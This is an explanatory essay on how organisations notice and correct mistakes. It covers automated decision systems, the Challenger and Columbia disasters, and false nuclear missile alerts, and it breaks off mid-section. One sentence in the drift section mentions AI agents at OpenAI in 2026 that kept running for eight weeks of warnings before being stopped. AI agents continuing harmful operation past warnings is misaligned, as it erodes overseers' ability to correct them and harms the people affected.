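# How automated decision systems affect whether organisations notice and correct their mistakes

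## How an organisation learns that it is wrong

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make, recommend or filter decisions that an organisation's staff used to make. Welfare agencies use them to calculate benefits and flag suspected fraud, insurers to approve or refuse treatment, and police forces to decide where to send patrols. Some of these decisions are wrong, as some of the staff's decisions were. Whether anyone corrects them depends on the organisation, and in particular on whether evidence of a mistake reaches someone who can change something. Sociologists, economists and management scholars studied this problem in factories, ministries and firms long before software did much of the work. They mostly explained it by what people notice and what they dare to pass on.

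### The error-correction loop

An error-correction loop is the process by which people observe an error, report it, believe the report, act on it and check again. An invented case shows how each step can fail. A tenant receives housing benefit, which depends on the earnings of everyone in her home. In March her adult son moves out. She sends in a form to report this, but the office has a nine-week backlog, and the benefit program keeps counting his wages until a clerk enters the form. Meanwhile, her benefit is £60 a week too low.

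Somebody first has to notice the mistake. The tenant may think the figure reflects a change in the rates, and nothing on a caseworker's screen looks odd. If the matter ends there, the result is a silent error, meaning a wrong decision that takes effect without any flag, complaint or review. If she telephones, the caseworker who answers learns of one mistake, and after several such calls in a month he may suspect a pattern. He can enter her form himself and take the next call, or he can tell his team leader that the backlog is cutting people's benefits. If he expects the team leader to hear this as grumbling about workload, he won't report the pattern.

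Suppose the tenant reports the mistake. The team leader opens the file, sees the son listed at the address, and dismisses the report because she decides the tenant is confused or dishonest. Even a team leader who believes him may be unable to act, because another department or a contractor controls the program's settings. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how states keep control over AI technology, Tran (2026) uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for the condition that evidence can reach a body with the power to require a response and carry out a correction. Tran is writing about national technology policy, but a benefits office can also fail this condition, for example if its complaints line has no route to whoever sets the rule.

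In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies calls such arrangements "accountability sinks": nobody who can be reached has the power to change a decision. A caseworker may sincerely apologise to a tenant but be unable to help, while the people who wrote the rule never hear from the tenant. An accountability sink can arise without bad intent. A ban on exceptions protects staff against accusations of favouritism, but it also means the organisation never gets the evidence an exception would have provided.

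If the department changes the program, somebody has to check again some weeks later whether the tenant received the right amount, because the next monthly run may restore the old household list. An office can easily skip this step, since closing the complaint feels like the end of the matter.

### The record and the world

The team leader checked the tenant's claim against the file. An auditor could go further and recalculate the benefit from the stored household list and wages, but getting the same figure would show only that the program applied its rule to its data. To find out where the son lives, the office needs an outside check, which compares a decision with evidence that the deciding system did not itself produce or select, such as the son's new lease or a visit to the flat. An organisation that tests its decisions only against its own records can be wrong about many tenants even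 when every decision matches those records.

Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes workers who lost an outside check and tried to get it back. A Christian Science Monitor review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, lists her fieldwork sites as three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank, an insurer and a telecommunications company. Before the mills computerised, operators judged the pulp with their senses, and one chewed it. Afterwards they sat in control rooms and read numbers. Burton-Jones's close reading of the book, *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, quotes Zuboff's finding that operators felt "a blunt mistrust of the electronic data". Pressing a key did not feel like acting on the pulp, and operators wondered whether they had done anything. Johnson's newsletter essay, *How does your organization know it's wrong —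 when AI does the knowing?*, recounts that some of them slipped back onto the mill floor to touch the equipment.

Touching the pipe was an independent check because it did not rely on the sensors or the software. But the operators were not necessarily right to distrust their screens. Some of their distrust came from unfamiliarity, and in the passages that Burton-Jones collects, operators who learned to interpret the data came to trust it and to see relationships in the process that they could not have felt by hand. The workers who stopped checking were more worrying. The Christian Science Monitor mentions operators who relied on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it appeared on a screen. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a critical review, describes others who used closed-circuit television to watch floors they had previously walked. The cameras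 provided some independent evidence, but only of the areas they were pointed at.

Records can also become inaccurate because people manipulate them. At one of the firms Zuboff studied, managers used a computer system to control how staff worked. Foremen who did not trust those managers to interpret the data correctly manipulated it, a problem that better sensors would not have solved. The managers kept treating the data as fact, even when many of them had reason to doubt it, because it gave them the certainty they wanted.

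### Why staff stop reporting

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two theorists of organisational learning, distinguished single-loop learning, which corrects an action, from double-loop learning, which corrects the goal or rule behind it. When the caseworker enters the tenant's form by hand, the learning is single-loop. It would be double-loop if the office stopped counting the wages of people whose departure forms are waiting in the backlog. Reports that call for a change like this are harder to make, because the change would amount to admitting that someone chose a bad rule. Argyris and Schön described "defensive routines", habits by which people spare themselves and their colleagues embarrassment and so keep its cause out of discussion. A team leader who thanks the caseworker warmly and puts "processing delays" on the agenda for next quarter is following such a routine. An office can become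 very good at repairing single cases in this way, but every repair removes a complaint that might have counted against the rule.

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) describe how the same reluctance can spread through a whole workforce. They define organisational silence as employees widely withholding information about potential problems. In a shorter essay, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace it to two beliefs among staff, that speaking up is dangerous and that it makes no difference. Both beliefs begin with managers. People dislike negative feedback and find it less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many managers also assume that employees put their own interests first, that those at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Managers who think this way ask for little feedback and treat objections as resistance.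 Staff conclude that nobody wants to hear from them and withdraw, which appears to confirm the managers' assumptions.

Rumour can also discourage people from speaking up. If one person dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the dissent was the reason, whether or not it was. Tall hierarchies make the problem worse, because senior managers seldom meet the people at the bottom and so seldom trust them. Managers may also mistake the silence for agreement. Asking staff directly may not work, since those who have learned to be careful will filter their answers too. Morrison and Milliken recommend rewarding people who share risky information and giving them anonymous channels, but they expect cynicism wherever staff are already used to keeping quiet.

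Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. They also report that 85 percent of the working MBA students they interviewed had felt unable to raise a concern. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, which warns that such silence can undermine error correction. The summary of that study in the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* also gives a figure of 85 percent. Both 85 percent figures may well come from the same interviews. They are good evidence that most people have kept quiet at work at some time, but weak evidence of how often the concern they withheld was about a serious error.

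*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that a similar distortion can arise without fear, from the way firms reward effort. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a manager wants to estimate some quantity, such as the share of benefit decisions that are wrong. An employee can investigate and produce an estimate, which is more accurate the harder she works. The manager has a rougher estimate of his own. He wants to reward effort, but if nobody will ever know more about the quantity than these two estimates, he can judge her report only by how close it comes to his own. This gives her an incentive to find out what he thinks.

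A simplified version shows how far this can go. Let S and B miss the truth by independent errors with variances s² and b², and let the employee also pick up a hint C about the manager's estimate, which misses B by an independent error with variance c². If she knows nothing else about X, the report that comes closest to B on average is a weighted average of S and C, and her own finding S receives the weight

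c² / (s² + b² + c²).

Suppose the error variance is 1 for an employee's investigation (s²), 4 for her manager's guess (b²) and 1 for her reading of his view (c²). Her investigation is then four times as precise as his guess, but it gets only one sixth of the weight in her report. If she knows his view exactly, c² is zero and her evidence has no effect on what she reports.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive contracts to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to centralise decisions. Overcoming Bias raises a fair objection: a manager in this position should hide his opinion until the last moment, but real managers surrounded by yes-men usually make theirs known. It suggests they do so because a manager's own boss will think less of him if his subordinates disagree with him. If so, the model understates the problem, because the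 manager chooses to keep c² close to zero. However, the argument depends on X staying unknown. If an outside check eventually reveals the true figure, the firm can reward workers for being close to it instead.

Organisations respond to bad news in different ways. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted them into three types. *The case for change*, a study of aviation workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, summarises these as pathological organisations, which hide information, bureaucratic ones, which restrain it, and generative ones, which value it. If a caseworker in a benefits office reported a backlog, a team leader in a pathological office would ask who else knew. In a bureaucratic office, she would tell him to use the proper channel, where the report would wait. In a generative office, she would pull the other files to look for the same problem. These are broad types rather than measurements,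 and the same office may well respond openly to news of a minor fault but quite differently to news about its director's favourite project.

### Errors that build up

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examines what happens when organisations fail to notice and correct their mistakes for a long time. It compares the public inquiries into three major disasters and finds common features, including rigid beliefs within the institutions, neglect of complaints from outside, and "decoy phenomena", which are visible problems that draw attention away from the dangerous one. In the benefits office, a campaign against fraudulent tenants could serve as a decoy. It would also give staff a reason to discount the people who telephone with evidence of mistakes.

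Turner's best-known idea is the incubation period, the time before a disaster when warning signs accumulate without being understood or acted on. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, describes how an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match, and how events that contradict those beliefs then build up unnoticed. Staff may come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed so far (the normalisation of deviance), or the organisation may drift towards unsafe operation through steps that each look reasonable. Turner also saw that inquiries give a clear structure to problems that were ill-structured at the time. Warnings therefore look plainer in a report than they did to the people who received them, so judging any failure fairly means asking what those people could have made of the evidence at the time.

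In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier defined a bureaucratic organisation as one that cannot correct its behaviour by learning from its errors. This is a harsher use of "bureaucratic" than Westrum's, and it has little to do with paperwork. A software firm with no forms would be bureaucratic in Crozier's sense if its customers' complaints never changed its product.

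### What automation can change

Automation can make mistakes easier to trace and correct. Ten caseworkers may each misunderstand a rule differently, and nobody may ever connect their mistakes. A program applies the same rule to everybody, so once staff confirm one mistake, an engineer can find every other tenant in the same position and the office can recalculate all their benefits together. Programs can also keep logs. An analyst could search these for tenants whose departure forms arrived before their benefit was corrected, and find the backlog problem without any caseworker having to risk reporting it.

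Zuboff argued that computers not only automate work but also "informate" it, turning activities that used to be opaque into information that others can examine. In a passage quoted by Burton-Jones, she wrote that workers with access to the electronic record could confront their managers on equal terms, because it showed what had happened. But this depended on access, and the Christian Science Monitor reports her finding that most managers were inclined to restrict information that might weaken their authority and welcome information that let them watch their staff. A log can therefore reveal an error that people hid if someone with a reason to look is allowed to read it.

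Automation can change who observes a case, who may object, how fast errors multiply and what is recorded. A caseworker who interviews a tenant may hear, without asking, that the tenant's son has a new flat, while a program receives only what somebody has entered. If interviews stop, the office loses a source of information it may not have known it had. To keep human observers, Johnson suggests withholding the AI's output in perhaps one case in ten and having staff do the analysis unaided, which would give the organisation an independent baseline. The proposal is sensible, but the essay includes no trial of it.

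Staff may lose the right to overrule an automated decision, or keep that right but find it too risky to use. Johnson points out that it makes sense for an employee to defer to the AI if nobody blames her for following it and she bears all the risk of questioning it. This incentive adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over contrary evidence.

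The faster an organisation makes decisions, the more wrong ones it makes during any delay in correcting a mistake. A caseworker who misapplies a rule to 20 files a week makes 180 wrong decisions in nine weeks, while a program that makes the same mistake on 20,000 files a week makes 180,000. The correction lag is the time from when an organisation first has evidence of an error to when it stops the faulty practice. If each office had its first evidence at the start, the lag is nine weeks in both cases.

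A log holds what its designers decided to keep. They may store the wages, the household list, the version of the rule and the name of the officer who approved the result, but provide no field for recording any doubts she had. An investigator who opens the log a year later will see that she approved the result, but not whether she doubted it.

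## Challenger: how repeated success made a known fault acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Engineers had known for more than eight years that this type of joint did not behave as designed. People made every decision to keep flying, with no software filtering the engineers' reports or recommending a launch. The case therefore provides a baseline for how much evidence an organisation can lose without automation.

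Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between segments, with the secondary ring as a backup in case the primary failed. A layer of putty kept heat away from both rings, and nobody expected hot gas to touch them.

### Eight years of evidence

In September 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Such an opening would loosen the grip on the O-rings just after ignition, when they had to seal. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed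 in January 1978 and January 1979. The first described proper sealing as "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

O-ring erosion first occurred on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring, the deepest damage ever found on a primary ring in a field joint. Managers did not mention it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. A year later, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint from "Criticality 1R" (a part that has a backup, but could destroy the shuttle if both failed) to "Criticality 1" (a part with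 no backup). NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, a programme manager involved in the waiver, told the Commission he had assumed that both seals would work most of the time.

Erosion returned in February 1984, and this time Thiokol's engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA kept flying on the basis of that margin, about 5 percent.

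Part of the damage came from a safety test. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. Putty could hide a leaking ring at low pressure, so they raised the pressure. The air then blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later reached the rubber through them. The share of flights with damage in the booster nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent as the test pressure increased from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. Both organisations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure to be sure that each joint passed its test.

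The coldest shuttle launch so far took place in January 1985, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Soot got past two primary O-rings in the field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Thiokol also ran bench tests to see whether a squeezed O-ring would stay in contact with metal as the metal moved away. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real joint, the secondary ring could be relied on to seal only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

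In June 1985 engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and the secondary ring was damaged too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which should have stopped flights until someone resolved the problem or gave good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The two most senior officials in the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

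Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his vice president on 31 July that the same failure in a field joint could cause "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but on 1 October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, opened a progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. In December Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although he was still working on a repair. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy later called the closure an error. Because of it, nobody raised the constraint in the reviews for Challenger's flight.

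### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together, and that evening they presented their case by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

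Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and, by his own recollection, said that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided among themselves to recommend launching.

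Lund told the Presidential Commission why he changed his mind, and his explanation is more useful than the remark about hats. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready, he said, but that evening he and his colleagues slipped into trying to prove that the joint would fail, and they could not. This meant that missing data counted in favour of launching. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get better data on how the O-rings behaved in the cold.

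When the call resumed, Stanley Reinartz of Marshall asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol's managers had not polled their engineers. Later that night Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about rough seas that might delay recovery of the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings because they considered the matter resolved at their level. The launch director later testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch.

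### The flights without damage

During the call someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F in October 1985 had also had soot behind a primary ring. Because leaks had happened on both a warm day and a cold one, temperature did not seem to matter. The participants were comparing flights that had suffered damage. Seven earlier flights had damage or heating in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and those temperatures suggest no clear pattern.

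The Presidential Commission added the flights on which nothing had happened.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | With field-joint damage | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 17 |

Every cold flight had damage, and about one warm flight in seven did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all fall among the seven damaged ones is

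C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. NASA and Thiokol had all the figures for this comparison by mid-January 1986, but neither had made it.

All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure, so the pressure might explain their damage. But among the fifteen flights whose field joints were tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had field-joint damage and only two of the eleven warm ones did, a pattern that chance alone would produce about once in 91 times. One of the twenty warm flights should be excluded because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. Including nozzle joints would have made the link between cold and damage harder to see, because about half of the warm flights had damage there.

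The complete table would have made it much harder to say that temperature was irrelevant, but it would not have proved that the joint would fail. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's. Marshall's managers could also cite two laboratory tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Test motors had fired at 40 to 49°F without damage, though technicians had smoothed the putty beforehand.

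### Why the damage stopped looking like a warning

In ten years of work on NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found the same sequence again and again: engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged the added risk, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each acceptance became a precedent for the next, a process she called the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996). The standard was originally no erosion of the rings at all, but by 1985 it had become erosion within past experience, which grew with every damaged ring that returned. Vaughan had set out to test the obvious "amoral calculation" explanation, that managers under schedule and budget pressure knew the danger and gambled, and she rejected it.

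Twenty-four safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle, the probability of 24 successes in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent. Even at a risk of 1 in 10, it would be about 8 percent.

In Vaughan's account, production pressure mattered as part of the background. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year, and people weighed safety against schedule so routinely that nobody needed to order them to cut corners. *System Effects*, a later essay of hers, adds that anomalies turned up on many parts on every mission, so one more did not stand out. Division of labour and hierarchy also kept relevant facts from decision-makers without anyone intending it, a problem known as structural secrecy. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the O-rings named low temperature as a concern. By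 the time it reached NASA headquarters, it was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

Vaughan also pointed out that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Even a waiver was a formal procedure with signatures. Managers were willing to delay launches for dangers they recognised, and had called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds. They would hardly have done that if they had expected to lose the shuttle.

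### Objections to Vaughan's account

The Presidential Commission had been harsher. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the flights to Russian roulette, and its report found that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of Marshall, the Commission believed managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* reports that, until Vaughan's book appeared, social scientists mostly explained the launch by groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts.

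Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, objected more sharply in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. Boisjoly and Thompson had not come to see the damage as normal, and they argued until their superiors overruled them. On this reading, Lund changed his vote because his boss told him to think like a manager while the company's biggest customer waited on the line.

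The official records also only partly fit the idea of normalisation, because NASA's classification of the joint became stricter, moving from 1R in 1980 to 1 in 1982. Yet managers who had signed the stricter rating kept relying on the backup seal, and documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

Normalisation explains the years up to 1984 well, but it explains the last seven months less well. By then Marshall had imposed a constraint, Thiokol had shown in a bench test that cold rings lost contact, and several engineers had described the coming failure in writing. Most of the relevant people knew about the fault, but the engineers who wanted to stop lacked the authority. The correction lag, from the water test of September 1977 to the accident, was eight years and four months. NASA did not fly another shuttle until September 1988, after it had redesigned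 the joint.

### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and again all seven crew members died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing. Foam was never supposed to come off, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), it had come off that part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and NASA had begun to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. In October 2002 an unusually large piece struck a booster. Managers gave it a lower status than earlier strikes of its kind, set a deadline for a fix, and then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

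The Board concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern of the O-rings. Many of the reforms made after Challenger had lapsed as budget cuts reduced the staff who oversaw contractors. The Board also rejected Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette as hindsight, because a player knows that the next shot may kill him, whereas NASA's managers saw no such risk.

This is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter that draws the parallel. Still, the foam record does not depend on her, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board as a whole held that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". Boisjoly and Ebeling had left a trail of increasingly worried memos about O-rings before Challenger, but investigators found no such trail about foam from the years before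 Columbia's last flight. This difference favours Vaughan's reading, because it suggests that by then the engineers, too, had stopped seeing a danger. Some of them did become concerned about the strike once Columbia was in orbit, but managers concluded that it posed no threat.

### Moving towards a boundary nobody can see

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general model of this kind of movement in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In the model, every possible way of doing a job is a point on a map with three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt if practice crosses the first edge, the workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and there is an accident if it crosses the third.

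Staff try out small variations in how they work. Managers favour the cheaper ones, which move the organisation away from bankruptcy, and staff favour the easier ones, which move them away from exhaustion. Together these preferences move the work towards the limit of safe operation, although nobody has chosen that direction. People learn about cost and effort every week, but they usually discover where the safety limit is only by crossing it. A safety campaign can push practice back for a while, but the pressures of cost and effort continue after it ends.

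Backups make it harder to see how close an organisation is to the limit of safe operation. If one safeguard fails and another catches the error, nothing visible happens, and staff may not notice that they have used up part of their safety margin. At NASA, belief in the secondary O-ring made damage to the primary ring look tolerable. Rasmussen therefore wanted organisations to make the limit visible and train people to recover when they are near it, because stricter rules alone would not remove the pressures that push work towards it.

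Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines several groups whose practices changed independently. In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Over the preceding years the helicopter crews, fighter pilots and air controllers had each adapted the written rules to suit their own work. Snook called this slow departure from written procedure "practical drift". Each adaptation worked well enough while the groups had little to do with one another. When they suddenly had to coordinate, each group relied on the others to follow written rules that those groups no longer followed.

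In *Drift into Failure* (2011), Sidney Dekker argued that the organisations meant to prevent drift can take part in it. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines, which lengthened the interval between greasings of a screw in the tail of its jets from a few hundred flight hours to roughly 2,500. The airline did this in several steps, each a small change from the last, and the regulator accepted them. In January 2000 the worn screw failed and 88 people died. NASA's Flight Readiness Reviews had a similar weakness. They were meant to catch problems like the O-rings, but each time NASA accepted the erosion at one review, it could cite that decision at the next as a reason to fly.

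### Can an organisation avoid such accidents?

In the first edition of *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are built into systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see, and a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A few failures, each harmless alone, will eventually combine to cause an accident. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add new parts that can interact. The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management, because operators need freedom to investigate surprises, but tight coupling leaves them time only to follow drilled procedures without question.

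A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, among them aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their staff handled dangerous, fast-moving work for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers found that these organisations rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes, had colleagues check one another, and in a crisis let whoever knew most take charge, whatever their rank. In an often-told story, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on a carrier's deck. The officers halted flying while the crew searched for it, and afterwards praised him in public.

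The dispute is hard to settle by counting accidents. A long safe record may mean that an organisation keeps finding its errors, or that the rare combination Perrow feared has not happened yet. The carriers also had ample money and a clear mission, which many organisations lack. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more close calls than the optimists would have predicted.

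Challenger is poor evidence for Perrow's theory, as he recognised. One known part failed in a way that engineers had described beforehand, and they had years to repair it. High-reliability research is more relevant, because the practices it describes were missing on 27 January, when the people who knew most about O-rings had the least authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also took this view, and compared NASA with three organisations that manage high risk successfully.

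### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

After an accident, an investigator can always find small departures from a standard and link them into an explanation. Nobody investigates organisations that depart from their standards just as much but have no accident. This is a serious objection to every theory of drift, and it applies to NASA, since the shuttle flew with many anomalies that never hurt anyone. L. Michael Weeks, who approved the 1983 waiver, told the Presidential Commission that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

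The objection can be tested by using only evidence and standards that existed before the accident, and for Challenger there was plenty of both. Thiokol had a written maximum of 0.090 inches of erosion, and in June 1985 its engineers measured 0.171. Marshall's staff blamed the excess on a faulty leak test of that nozzle joint and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, put it to Mulloy that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joint was suspect too. An engineer could have raised the same point in June 1985 without knowing that an accident would follow.

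The objection is stronger for the decision to launch Columbia. NASA could have known that shedding foam violated the specification, but nobody had tested what a piece would do to the front edge of a wing, and investigators found no record of mounting concern about foam before the flight. The objection is weaker for the days after the strike, when managers had heard their engineers' concerns. At OpenAI in 2026, warnings came for eight weeks before anyone stopped the agents, and the dates of those warnings matter because they show what people knew at the time.

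An organisation can also apply the test to itself as a rough measure of drift. Before operations begin, it writes down the limit at which it would stop. If a later measurement passes that limit and work continues under a new explanation, the organisation is drifting, even if no accident follows.

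## Missile warning and Patriot: operators who doubted the machine and operators who did not

Officers who watch for a missile attack have minutes to judge a warning, whereas NASA's managers had years to reconsider the O-rings. The officers rely on computers to turn signals from satellites and radars into a count of incoming missiles. Between 1979 and 1983 these computers falsely reported nuclear attacks on the United States and the Soviet Union, and officers on both sides recognised the errors. In 2003 American air-defence crews in the Iraq war acted on false reports, and their missiles killed two British airmen and one American.

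### How the American warning system worked

Four command posts watched for an attack on North America. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the sensor data and sent its results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers, and to two Pentagon command centres. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, describes two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and radars later tracked the missile. Something that caused a false detection by a heat sensor was unlikely to cause one by radar as well. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts, so an officer in Nebraska could compare NORAD's missile count with what those sensors had detected.

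Officers were practised at handling false indications. In the eighteen months to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conference calls and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They moved up to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders, only four times, and never convened the final level, which included the president. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

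### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, the White House military aide William Odom (1979) relayed an account of the incident by Harold Brown, the defence secretary. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the National Security Archive puts the total on the warning screens at 1,400. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown said a threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

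By then ten fighters were taking off, and the president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* mentions only a preliminary warning to missile crews, which could be consistent with Brown's account. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was also trying to reassure the president.

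A well-known story about that night is less certain. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, a former White House official, in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by telephone that 2,200 missiles were incoming. He was a minute from calling the president when he heard in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Kimball dates the call to June 1980.

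Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's investigators worked on the problem for four months but could not reproduce the failure. Their commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD then built a separate site for testing software, so that test data could no longer reach the live system. This was a sensible repair even without a known cause, because it would prevent this kind of error whether a person or a computer caused it.

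### June 1980: a failed component

On 28 May 1980 SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a display at a Pentagon command centre showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned on 3 June. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night from declassified documents, which differ on some details.

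| Minutes from first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a conference |
| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
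| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point a display showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

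Investigators traced the fault to a chip worth less than 50 cents. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed clear, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending out.

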